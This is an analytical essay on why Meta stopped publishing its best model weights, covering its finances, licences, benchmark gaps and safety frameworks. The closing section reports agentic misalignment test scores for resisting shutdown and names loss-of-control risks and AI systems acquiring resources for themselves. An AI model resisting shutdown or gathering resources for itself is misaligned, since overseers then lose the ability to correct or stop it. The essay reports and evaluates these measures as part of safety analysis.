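The messages that made headlines don't explain why Meta published the weights. In October 2023, Al-Dahle told the researcher Hugo Touvron, "Our goal needs to be GPT-4", and said Meta had to learn to build frontier models and "win this race", according to *Meta execs obsessed over beating OpenAI's GPT-4 internally, court filings reveal* (2025). He dismissed Mistral, a French developer of open models, as "peanuts for us". The Verge's *Inside Meta's race to beat OpenAI* describes other exhibits in which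 employees worried about press coverage of pirated data.

Al-Dahle's message confirms that three months after Llama 2 came out, he was thinking about catching up. It doesn't show whether he or anyone else was also concerned about concentrated power, because an open model as good as GPT-4 would have served both purposes.

### Comparing the accounts

| Account | Who gives it, and how they know | Meta's answer |
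|---|---|---|
| 2023: Meta opened Llama 2 to improve it faster and catch up | Named executives who took part, in Goldman | Its own executives gave the account |
| July 2025: leaders of the new laboratory discussed a closed model | Two unnamed people "with knowledge of the matter", quoted by Siegler | Position "unchanged", with both open and closed models to come |
| December 2025: Avocado may be closed | Unnamed people familiar with the plans, in CNBC and Wagner and Griffin | It told CNBC that training was on schedule |
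| On leaving Meta: Llama 4 cost its team Zuckerberg's confidence | LeCun, a senior scientist outside the language-model team, in The Decoder | None quoted |
| April 2026: open versions will follow, but not of some of the largest models | Unnamed sources, in Axios | None quoted |

In all the accounts, Llama 4's failure came first, the new leaders preferred a closed flagship, and the final decision belonged to Zuckerberg, who controlled about 61% of Meta's voting shares in 2024. The accounts don't show how much each reason mattered to him. He may have hired people who favoured closed models because he was already leaning that way, or they may have persuaded him after they arrived.

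None of these accounts describes a meeting where someone argued that closing the best model would concentrate power, or where that worry changed a decision. Wang's wish to democratize access comes closest. It fits the reading that Meta is pursuing the same goal by other means, but it would also suit a consumer product strategy.

Journalists tend to ask about money and rivalries, so a discussion of power could have taken place without reaching the press. But staff who disliked the change would have had an obvious reason to tell reporters if their bosses had dismissed an objection about power. LeCun would have been especially likely to mention it, since he cares about concentrated power and has been indiscreet about much else at Meta. Wang's group kept to itself, though, so he may not have been present. His silence therefore makes it only slightly less likely that the leadership seriously debated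 the question.

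## The new laboratory, the hiring and the spending

Meta must report its spending and revenue every quarter, so its accounts depend much less than news coverage does on who chose to talk to a reporter. They leave out most of what an outsider would want to know about the AI business, but they show how much Meta was spending when it closed its best models and how little it was earning from selling access to them.

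### Building the laboratory

*Meta ramps up AI efforts* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that in June 2025, two months after Llama 4's poor reception, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale prepares the data that other companies use to train AI. According to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, Meta's shares carry no votes, and the terms resembled those of earlier deals that Microsoft, Amazon and Google made with three other AI startups. The price implies that Scale was worth about $29 billion, so Meta's money paid for a valuable stake as well as for recruiting Wang.

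Fortune (2025) obtained the memo in which Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs. He put the existing model, product and research teams into the new division, added a laboratory for the next generation of models, and made Wang Chief AI Officer. He promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" and said he would do what it took for Meta to lead. Those aims are compatible, but a company that wants to lead has a reason not to share its advances.

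Within two months, Wang split the division into four groups: TBD Lab for the leading models, Fundamental AI Research, a product group and an infrastructure group. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors saw superintelligence mainly as a way to improve Meta's products, keep people using them and sell more ads.

At least two of the new researchers went back to OpenAI within weeks. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division but spared TBD Lab, and in May 2026 it cut about 8,000 jobs across the whole company. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) puts the severance cost at $1.2 billion, or about $150,000 per job. By the end of September, Meta had 66,775 employees, 15% fewer than a year earlier. But its total pay bill had grown in the second quarter, even excluding severance, because of the technical staff it had hired over the past year.

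### The pay offers

Meta has confirmed that it pays AI researchers a lot, but only as part of its total costs, and the figures for individual offers come from rivals and the press. On the day of Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, Meta (2025) told investors it expected pay to be the second-largest cause of rising expenses in 2026, after infrastructure. That October it mentioned the cost of "AI talent", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

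On his brother's podcast in June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Altman was trying to keep his staff and had reason to make Meta look desperate. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest, because only a few senior people had received offers of that size and the money wasn't all a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus.

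Journalists then reported several packages:

- Wired said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff up to $300 million over four years. Meta's spokesperson replied that people were greatly exaggerating the offers for their own purposes.
- Bloomberg put the package for Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's language-model team, at more than $200 million over several years.
- The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and accepted about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg.
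- The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch joined Meta a few months later on terms that neither side has published.

These figures aren't directly comparable. Much of the pay is in shares, so its value depends on Meta's share price and how long the person stays. The Tulloch figure was also based on top bonuses and an exceptional rise in the share price, so it is closer to a maximum than an estimate.

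If the report about Deitke is right, his package averages $62.5 million a year. Under its 2026 plans, Meta would spend that much on data centres and chips about every four hours. Fifty such packages would cost $3.1 billion a year, or a little over 2% of the planned capital expenditure. The offers show how badly Zuckerberg wanted to catch up, but pay is a small part of the cost.

### Data centres and chips

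Meta's capital expenditure has almost doubled twice since 2024.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Leading language model released that year | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $39.2 billion | Llama 3.1 | Yes |
| 2025 | $72.2 billion | Llama 4 | Yes |
| 2026 | $135–145 billion (planned) | Muse Wonder | No |

In January, Meta (2026) planned to spend $115–135 billion that year and attributed the increase to both the new laboratory and its existing business. Three months later, Meta (2026) raised the range to $125–145 billion, mainly because it expected components to cost more. Part of the increase therefore paid for higher equipment prices instead of more computing power. The latest range comes from the third-quarter results, published on 21 October.

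Investors disliked this spending at first. Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reported that Meta's shares plunged in October 2025 when Zuckerberg announced even higher spending and said he wanted to be sure Meta was "not underinvesting". A year later, the analyst Jesse Cohen said in Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) that the market had begun to reward Meta for having "a compelling product story". So Zuckerberg had reason to show investors something Meta could sell, though they couldn't force him to because he controls most of the votes.

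Paying for all this has become harder. Free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital expenditure, was $784 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third, Meta (2026) took in $32.79 billion from operations and spent $34.91 billion on capital expenditure, leaving it $2.12 billion short. The accounts for that quarter also include a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement over teenagers' mental health, but Meta can pay it over ten years, so most of the charge probably hadn't yet reduced its cash.

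Meta has $82 billion in cash and investments, so it can cover that shortfall for a long time. Still, it has borrowed more, is developing a one-gigawatt data centre in Texas with the investment firm BlackRock, and will create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027. Meta will first give shareholders one of these for each share they own, which leaves voting power unchanged. It can then sell more of them to pay for AI without weakening Zuckerberg's control, as the stock strategist Andrew Rocco pointed out in KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026).

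Meta's board gave Zuckerberg's continued leadership as one of its reasons for the new shares. This counts slightly against the other-means reading, on which Meta should be giving up power elsewhere as it closes its best models. Many founders keep special shares, and controlling a company isn't the same as controlling AI. But if billions of people use agents that Meta runs, whoever controls Meta will also have considerable power over those people.

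### What Meta now sells

Meta introduced its public API in the summer of 2026 with Muse Spark 1.1. It soon offered the model to American developers through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, and said it would add other distributors. In October it began selling Muse Wonder through the API and Muse Code, its coding tool, according to *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026). Google Cloud began offering three Meta models in November.

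Meta also sells to people who don't write software. Its personal agent, also called Muse, launched in September 2026 and is free for most users. Subscriptions to Muse and Muse Code cost up to $200 a month. Another subscription, Meta One, adds AI features to Meta's older apps. More than a million businesses a week use Meta's agents to answer customers or complete sales. Zuckerberg wants businesses to pay for many of these products only when they get results, much as they do for ads.

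None of this yet changes where Meta's money comes from.

| $ billion | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Advertising | 59.4 | 63.1 |
| Other revenue from the apps | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Capital expenditure | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 0.8 | −2.1 |

The third-quarter advertising figure is from AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*. Advertising brought in just under 98% of revenue in both quarters. The "other" revenue line includes the API, subscriptions and paid WhatsApp messages, and the paid messages were one of the two main reasons it grew in the second quarter. Even if all "other" revenue had come from selling AI, it would have covered about 3% of capital expenditure.

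The agent loses money for now. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by the October earnings call, and about a quarter of them use it on any given day. Zuckerberg said the agent takes a lot of computing power, and that Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. He said Meta doesn't charge everyone from the start because he wants to build a network first, and he thinks Muse will become more valuable as more people and businesses join. The free version serves his promise of wide access, but it is also an ordinary way to launch a product that improves as more people use it.

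Analysts disagree widely about how much the agent will earn. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* cites a Deutsche Bank estimate of $2.4 billion to $36 billion in 2030. Citi expects $27 billion. At the top subscription price of $2,400 a year, Meta would need one million subscribers to reach the lowest figure and 15 million to reach the highest. It may also take a small cut of purchases people make through the agent.

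### Did rising costs close the models?

Meta released the weights of its best model in 2024, when it spent $39.2 billion, and those of Llama 4 in 2025, when it spent far more. High spending alone therefore doesn't explain why Meta later closed its models.

There is also a more basic problem with this explanation. Once Meta has trained a model, the money is gone whether or not it publishes the weights. If developing the model cost $F$, and it then earns $\pi_{\text{closed}}$ if Meta keeps it or $\pi_{\text{open}}$ if Meta publishes it, the advantage of keeping it is

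$$(\pi_{\text{closed}} - F) - (\pi_{\text{open}} - F) = \pi_{\text{closed}} - \pi_{\text{open}}$$

The development cost is the same whether a model is published or kept closed, so the earlier condition for publishing left it out. The choice is the same for a $10 billion model and a $100 million model if publishing changes later earnings by the same amount.

Costs can still matter indirectly. A company that expects to pay for another, larger model may want this one to help fund it, and revenue is more useful when cash is short. This explanation fits Meta better in 2026 than in 2024. Meta didn't run short of free cash until the third quarter, several months after it chose to keep Muse Spark closed, but its executives could anticipate the costs because they had published their spending plans in January.

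Capital expenditure is also a poor measure of what Meta's models cost. The same data centres choose posts for Instagram and ads for Facebook, and Meta doesn't publish a separate figure for training its models. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told analysts in July that language models were already improving recommendations and the matching of ads to people. Third-quarter revenue rose by more than $13 billion from a year earlier, nearly all of it from ads. We can't tell how much of that growth came from AI, but Meta could have earned that part just as well with published weights. Advertising lets Meta recover its AI spending in a way that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly can't, so rising costs put less pressure on Meta to sell access than on a company that only builds models.

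### Revenue that hadn't arrived

Present revenue doesn't explain Meta's decision to close Muse Spark either, because the company had almost no AI sales to protect. It withheld the weights in April 2026, about three months before the model had a public API, and Li expects the AI businesses to start adding revenue only in 2027.

Expected revenue explains the timing better. In December 2025, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Meta could sell access to a closed model, and by July 2026 Zuckerberg was describing "a large enterprise opportunity" to investors. A company that plans to start charging for its models within a year has a reason not to get customers used to downloading its best one before then.

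On the July call, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked whether the spread of open-weight models changed the case for Meta's closed ones. Zuckerberg replied that open models don't take away from Meta's API business, because someone still has to run them and Meta has the computing power to do it efficiently.

The point about sales is fair, but publishing the weights could still reduce Meta's profit. Suppose, with invented prices, that processing a million tokens costs $1 and Meta charges $3 while it is the only seller. If Meta publishes the weights, other hosts offer the same model for $1.20 and Meta matches them, it may sell just as many tokens, but its profit on each million falls from $2 to 20 cents. It is then selling little more than computing power. Earlier on the same call, Zuckerberg said Meta expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence" than on selling computing power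 directly. Publishing the best model would put most of that extra margin at risk, unless Meta's licence stopped other hosts from competing on price.

The argument works best for the API and Muse Code, whose customers know how to switch hosts. It is weaker for the personal agent, which could turn out to be the larger business. Few people who use an agent on WhatsApp would rent a server and run the model themselves, so Meta could publish the weights and keep most of these customers. Competitors could build rival agents with the same model, but they would still lack Meta's 3.6 billion daily users. The argument is also weaker because models become obsolete quickly. If Meta published Muse Wonder now, it would lose a year or so of access sales, and perhaps some customers who would have stayed for later models. It wouldn't lose 2030's revenue, because a model from 2026 will be obsolete long before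 then.

So expected revenue gives Meta a reason to close its models, but possibly not a very large one. Meta takes in more than $60 billion a quarter and could have afforded to publish Muse Wonder.

On the July call, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how a return to open source fitted with making money from AI. In his answer, Zuckerberg explained why the new team had needed time before publishing anything. He said a closed model built only for Meta's own purposes can be uneven, but one that strangers will use for everything has to be well-rounded, which takes more work. Yet by July, Meta was selling a version of Muse Spark to outside developers, who also want a well-rounded model. Zuckerberg didn't mention danger in either of his answers about open models that day.

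### Reading motive from accounts

Meta's finances are strong evidence that its incentives changed. By October 2026 it was charging for Muse Wonder while spending more cash than its business brought in, which would tempt any company to keep its model weights private.

But the figures would be the same if Zuckerberg had closed the model because he feared misuse. His willingness to spend doesn't reveal his motive either, since a person would build a lot of data centres whether they believed everyone should have a superintelligent agent or wanted to own the company that supplies those agents.

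Meta's later financial accounts could be more informative. If AI revenue grows from 2027 and Meta's open models fall further behind its closed ones, the view that Meta changed course for business reasons will gain support, especially if Meta can't name a danger that explains the gap. Meta will be giving up revenue for openness, which it never had to do with Llama, if it narrows the gap while AI revenue is growing. Outsiders will struggle to measure that lost revenue unless Meta starts reporting AI sales separately from revenue from WhatsApp messages.

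## The models and licences Meta released

Until July 2024, each new generation of Llama was the best language model Meta had ready, and outsiders could get its weights. Since April 2026, Meta has withheld the weights of every model that was its best at launch, and each Muse model whose weights it has released was already behind another Meta model. The table omits smaller updates, such as Llama 3.2 and 3.3, and gives the total number of weights in each model's largest version.

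| Date | Model | Size | Weights available to download? | Licence | Meta's best that day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | 65 billion | To approved researchers | Research only | Yes |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 70 billion | Yes | Meta's own | Yes |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 70 billion | Yes | Meta's own | Yes, with a larger one in training |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | Yes | Meta's own, looser | Yes |
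| April 2025 | Llama 4 | 400 billion | Yes | Meta's own | No, Behemoth was stronger |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Not published | No | | Yes |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not published | No | | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Probably 816 billion | No | | Yes |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 | No |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Not published | No | | Yes |
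| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Not published | No | | Yes (Full) |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Yes | Muse Model License | No |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | Not published | No | | No |

Llama 4 doesn't quite fit either period. Its launch announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, also previewed Behemoth, "our most powerful yet", as a teacher for the new models. Meta used Behemoth's outputs to help train the models it published, and planned to publish Behemoth too. A year earlier, it had similarly released Llama 3 while the 405-billion-weight model was still in training. Meta released that model three months later, but it never released Behemoth.

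Muse Spark broke much more clearly with Meta's open releases. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because Meta offered API access only to selected partners. At launch, Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions. It then upgraded the closed model three times in under five months.

Meta restricted its best October model, Muse Wonder Full, even more tightly. It had no public API at launch and was available only to Muse Code subscribers, so other companies couldn't build products on it even if they were willing to pay. Muse Wonder, by contrast, went on sale through the API at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*.

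Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "a much larger and more advanced class of models" than Muse Spark, according to Newsbricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026). If it is much larger, it probably has well over 816 billion weights, and few outsiders could run it. In 2025, he gave investors this difficulty as one reason for not publishing everything, but hosting companies can run models for customers who can't run them themselves.

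### What the Llama licences restricted

Llama 2 was the first Llama model whose licence allowed commercial use, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users on the day it was released needed Meta's permission, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Very few companies were that large, and a startup that later grew past the limit would keep its rights.

The Verge's *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023) gives the threshold in daily users and reports that the licence also barred developers from using Llama to train other models. Because of these limits, the licence did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and researchers at Radboud University called Meta's use of the term misleading. Joelle Pineau, who wanted Meta to release its models widely, told The Verge that the limits struck a necessary balance between the benefits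 of sharing and the possible costs to Meta's business. Meta's licences therefore already reflected its commercial interests when it did not sell access to Llama itself.

With Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other models. Developers who released a model improved this way had to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The change made Llama 3.1 the high point of Meta's openness in licence terms as well as in model capability.

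Meta later refused to license some models to people living in the European Union or companies based there. The restriction covered Llama 4 and the Llama 3.2 models that handle images, though people and companies in the EU could still use products that others had built with them. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, and the exclusion could be a sincere response to legal risk. But a German software company, for example, couldn't legally run or adapt Llama 4 itself, which open weights are supposed to allow.

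### The Muse Model License

Muse Spark Open has a new licence with a much lower commercial threshold. Financial Express reports that if a company and its affiliates had more than $20 million in gross revenue over the past 12 months, the company must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model or its derivatives. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives the threshold as $20 million a month, which would exempt many more companies. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, also lists a compulsory "Built with Muse" label and an acceptable use policy that prohibits some uses.

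Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has none of these restrictions. Anyone can use, change, host or sell the model, as long as they keep the existing legal notices.

| | Llama 3.1 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a separate agreement? | Companies with over 700 million monthly users, for any use | Nobody | Companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue, to sell access |
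| Compulsory label | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse" |
| Can developers train other models on its outputs? | Yes, with "Llama" in the new model's name | Yes | Yes, but Meta's terms still apply |
| Does Meta prohibit some uses? | Yes | No | Yes |

The Muse Model License lets developers distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express. But Lambert warns that the licence's conditions extend to the model's outputs and derivatives, so it isn't clear how safely a company can use the model to produce training data. If someone trains a small model on Muse Spark Open's answers, a large host could need Meta's agreement to sell access to that small model too.

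The Llama and Muse thresholds affect different companies. Under the Llama licences, a company like Google needed permission even for internal use, while a hosting company with $50 million in revenue could sell access freely. Under the Muse Spark Open licence, that hosting company needs a contract with Meta, but a bank with billions in revenue can use the model for its own research and applications without permission.

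If Meta's aim was to keep AI out of the hands of a few giant companies, the old clause served that aim better. The new clause covers the companies most likely to compete with Meta's API, which are also the hosts most people need to use a model this large.

Lambert says other developers of open models have set similar thresholds so they can negotiate a share of what hosts earn. A share like that limits how cheaply hosts can sell. If processing a million tokens costs a host $c$ and the developer takes a fraction $s$ of the price, the host breaks even at

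$$p = \frac{c}{1-s}$$

Suppose serving the model costs a host $1 and the developer takes 30% of the host's revenue. The host must then charge $1.43 to break even, and the developer gets 43 cents of that. If the developer also serves customers directly at the same price and cost, it makes the same 43 cents, so it no longer loses much when customers choose another host. No host can charge less without losing money. The licence lets Meta make such agreements, whatever it actually charges. Seven platforms offered the model on the first day, so the licence hasn't kept hosts away.

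Many people can run Muse Glimmer themselves, so Meta has much less hosting revenue to protect and the generous licence costs it little. The licence also suits the model's purpose. Meta describes Muse Glimmer as a model for local agents, which need deep access to their owners' schedules, messages and files. People who trust an agent with their private files have good reason to want a model that nobody else controls.

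### How far behind the best model?

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its best model was available to download. The most useful measure for comparing Meta's models since then is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers and combines each model's results into one score.

Meta reports a score of 39 for Muse Spark Open. According to Free Press Journal, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full 56 and Muse Wonder 52. Meta's best model therefore scored 17 points higher than its best downloadable one, or 13 points higher counting only models available to developers through a public API. For comparison, only five points separated Anthropic's best model from the best models of OpenAI and Google.

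These scores come from the same version of the index. Meta launched the models three days apart, and Artificial Analysis didn't replace version 4.3 until 27 October. Meta's score of 39 also looks plausible based on an outside assessment. Lambert considers Muse Spark Open stronger than Mistral Large 4, which scored 38, and places it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Neither score is comparable with results from earlier in the year. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Atom Heart Magazine's *Meta Muse Ember* (2026) reports that its score was 37 by November. Most of that fall probably came from harder tests.

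| Date and version of the index | Meta's best model | Meta's best downloadable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2026, an earlier version | Muse Spark, 52 | Llama 4 Maverick, 18 | 34 |
| 15 October 2026, version 4.3 | Muse Wonder Full, 56 | Muse Spark Open, 39 | 17 |
| 27 October 2026, version 5 | Muse Wonder Full, 50 at most | Muse Spark Open, 32 at most | Unknown |

The April scores come from WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models. They suggest that the gap was widest on the day Muse Spark came out, when Meta's best downloadable model was a year old. Muse Spark Open then closed a good part of it, but because the tests changed, we can't say it closed exactly half.

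The limits for version 5 come from the results Artificial Analysis (2026) published with it. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can't have scored higher than 50. The best models with published weights, both Chinese, scored 32, so Muse Spark Open scored no more than 32 if Artificial Analysis tested it on the new version.

Open models in general did worse on the new version of the index. The gap between the best model overall and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12, counting as open a Kimi model whose weights weren't out yet. More of the new index uses private questions, which developers can't prepare for, and most open models scored under 10% on its new test of scientific work. So the 17-point gap may understate the difference for difficult research and overstate it for everyday tasks.

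Muse Ember scored 36 in Meta's comparison, above every model with published weights in the new version's October results and one point below Muse Spark 1.3. The two sets of scores should be comparable, because Claude Haiku 5.5 gets 36 in both Artificial Analysis's announcement and Meta's comparison. Meta's smallest closed model therefore appears to be at least four points ahead of its best open one.

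The distance looks smaller when measured in time. Muse Spark Open came out 190 days after the original Muse Spark, but is a different model. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) cites a report that Meta based it on Muse Spark 1.2 and trained it further for safety, and Lambert independently thought this was likely. He estimates that the extra training lowered its score on the index by about one point.

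Meta released the closed version of Muse Spark 1.2 after publishing *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* on 9 July. By 10 August, it was promising to publish Muse Spark 1.2's weights. Outsiders therefore waited between 66 and 98 days for a downloadable version.

That is quick compared with 190 days, but it looks long by Zuckerberg's own standard. He wrote in August that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If so, Meta had kept most of that value for itself by the time it published. Meta spent part of the wait on safety training, so it may not have delayed the release to protect its lead. Either way, outsiders gained lasting control of a capable model only after Meta had moved on.

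### Lambert's assessment

Lambert called Muse Spark Open, released in October, the strongest American open model by quite some margin. Excluding it and Beam, the first model from the American startup Reflection, he counted more than 20 Chinese open models better than the best Western one. He thought the week's releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

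He still placed it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had come out in July and August. Arab 48 reports similar results from Meta's own tests. Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one coding test, against 85 for Kimi K3, but did better on a test of choosing and using software tools.

Lambert has found that companies adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. After the release, a company that won't use a Chinese model could run a much stronger model on its own machines than it could before. This supports the anti-concentration argument, even though slightly stronger weights were already on the internet.

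Lambert's main complaint is the licence, which he says combines nearly every restriction he has criticised in open models over the past few years. He expects many people to ignore it and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Almost nobody obeyed similar rules about labels. He thinks the complicated terms are an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

Meta may have chosen terms that hurt adoption of its own models, which is a problem for a simple version of the business reading. But companies misjudge their interests, and terms that put off some developers could still be profitable if they bring in money from large hosts. Legal uncertainty also affects some users more than others. A two-person startup can ignore a clause that a hospital's lawyers will take seriously, and hospitals are among the users that open weights are meant to help.

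### Which motive fits the releases

Meta's decision to keep Muse Ember closed is the hardest to explain by principle, because Meta says the model stays below its thresholds for high risk, according to Atom Heart Magazine. If Ember, Meta's "smallest" model, is smaller even than Muse Glimmer, it has fewer than 30 billion weights and could run on one consumer graphics card. Had Meta released the weights, many people could then have had their own copy of a model that outscored every downloadable one on the October index.

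Keeping Ember closed makes commercial sense. It is built for routine calls, and a customer may need millions of them. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) quotes Meta as saying, "Muse Wonder plans, Muse Ember handles the volume." A cheap model that customers use constantly can earn more than an expensive one they use rarely, but other hosts could easily undercut Meta if they had the weights.

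Ember fits the view that Meta is pursuing the same goal by other means better than the view that Meta is acting on principle. By Meta's figures, Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5's best score at about a third of the cost, so more developers can afford capable AI, but they get no control over the model. Meta also began by offering its most capable model only to paying subscribers, which seems inconsistent with an aim of equipping everyone equally.

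Ember also shows what outsiders lose when Meta keeps the weights of its largest models to itself. According to Mint, Alexandr Wang confirmed that Meta used Muse Wonder Full to train Ember. A company that has the weights of a very strong model can use them to make small, cheap models for its own purposes. Outsiders can do this with Muse Spark Open, subject to the licence, but only Meta can do it with the weights of Muse Wonder Full.

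Muse Spark Open is the harder release to explain as a business decision, because Meta gave away a model closely related to one it sells, Muse Spark 1.2, which is listed on the *Models* page of its API documentation. However, Meta had already introduced a stronger replacement. Twenty-five days later it began selling Ember, which costs $0.14 per task on the index, against $2.39 for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta was therefore about to lose much of what it could have earned from the Spark models anyway.

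The timing of the August promise is better evidence of principle than the release itself. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported the promise on 10 August. Muse Spark 1.2 was probably the best model Meta had released by then, because Muse Spark 1.3 didn't appear until September. If Meta had published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in August, outsiders would again have had its best public model, as they did in 2024.

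Meta may have made the promise knowing that a better model was almost ready, in which case it risked little. But a company concerned only with API sales could have promised an older model, or none. The promise therefore makes it more likely that Zuckerberg values openness for more than the money it earns. The licence, Muse Ember and the closing of Muse Wonder all suggest that he values it much less than Meta's commercial interests, unless Meta can show that Muse Wonder's weights would be dangerous in a way that Muse Spark Open's are not.

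## Safety documents as a test of the safety explanation

When Zuckerberg cited safety as his reason for caution about open source in July 2025, Meta had already published rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. It has since revised those rules and reported how several models scored under them. If Meta kept models closed for safety reasons, it would have withheld the weights of only those that were too dangerous under its rules.

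### Three levels of danger

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) started from catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to the events that could cause them. In one scenario, a small group with modest skills makes a known chemical or biological weapon. Meta would test whether a model had the abilities the scenarios required, then assign it one of three risk levels. On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which kept the three levels but changed the conditions for assigning them and their consequences.

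| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A threat scenario would happen only with this model, and Meta can't reduce the risk. **Stop development.** | Further development could contribute substantially to a scenario, or releasing the model would make one possible and Meta can't reduce the risk. **Develop with mitigations.** |
| High | The model helps significantly with a scenario. **Do not release.** | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to a scenario. **Deploy with mitigations.** |
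| Moderate | The model gives no significant help. **Release.** | The model couldn't contribute substantially. **Deploy.** |

Meta adopted the new version the day before it launched Muse Spark, a model that probably reached the high level in chemistry and biology. It's reasonable to suspect that Meta softened "Do not release" because it was about to release such a model, though it could probably have launched Muse Spark under either version. The old rules required Meta to add safeguards until the risk was moderate, so "Do not release" applied only until then.

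The 2026 rules are stricter in some ways than the 2025 ones. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the 2025 threshold for cyberattacks seemed very high. In one scenario, a model had to break into a fully patched corporate network with the best available security, alone from start to finish. The 2026 version requires only that the network have typical security. Meta also added the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, change or shut down an AI system, and promised a safety report for every frontier release, open or closed.

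Muse Spark falls just within one of Meta's new limits. Meta gave a score of at most 50% on a test of agentic misalignment, which covers behaviour such as resisting shutdown, as an example of an acceptable result. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists scores of 47.7% for Muse Spark, 51.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and zero for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Meta calls the limit illustrative and uses many other tests, but this limit was lenient for a model it was about to launch.

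Meta also removed its 2025 statement that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", within the framework's rules. The matching passage in the 2026 version still calls transparency a benefit of sharing weights, and the change log doesn't list the deletion. Meta could have made its safety rules stricter without dropping that intention, since the rules could already block a dangerous release, so the deletion looks more like a change of release policy.

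By October, Meta had a third set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) claims that the safeguards under this framework are the company's strongest so far against cyber misuse and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Newsbricks (2026) adds that Meta wanted to preserve the model's advanced cyber abilities for defenders. The reported results for Muse Wonder use the same levels and three kinds of danger as the April rules, so the new framework probably kept much of their structure.

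### Where concentrated power would fit

The 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The April 2026 version adds loss of control, and lists nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and AI-operated machinery, such as drone swarms, for further study. Neither version lists concentration of power, by Meta or anyone else. The closest items are AI systems acquiring money or computers for themselves and people gradually ceding oversight to AI. Both concern power passing to the AI rather than to the company that owns it.

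Meta's criteria almost guarantee this omission. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, catastrophic and new, and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. If a company slowly gained control over the agents billions of people use, the danger would probably not meet the last condition, at least until it was too late to undo. Meta says its other safety processes deal with harms that develop gradually.

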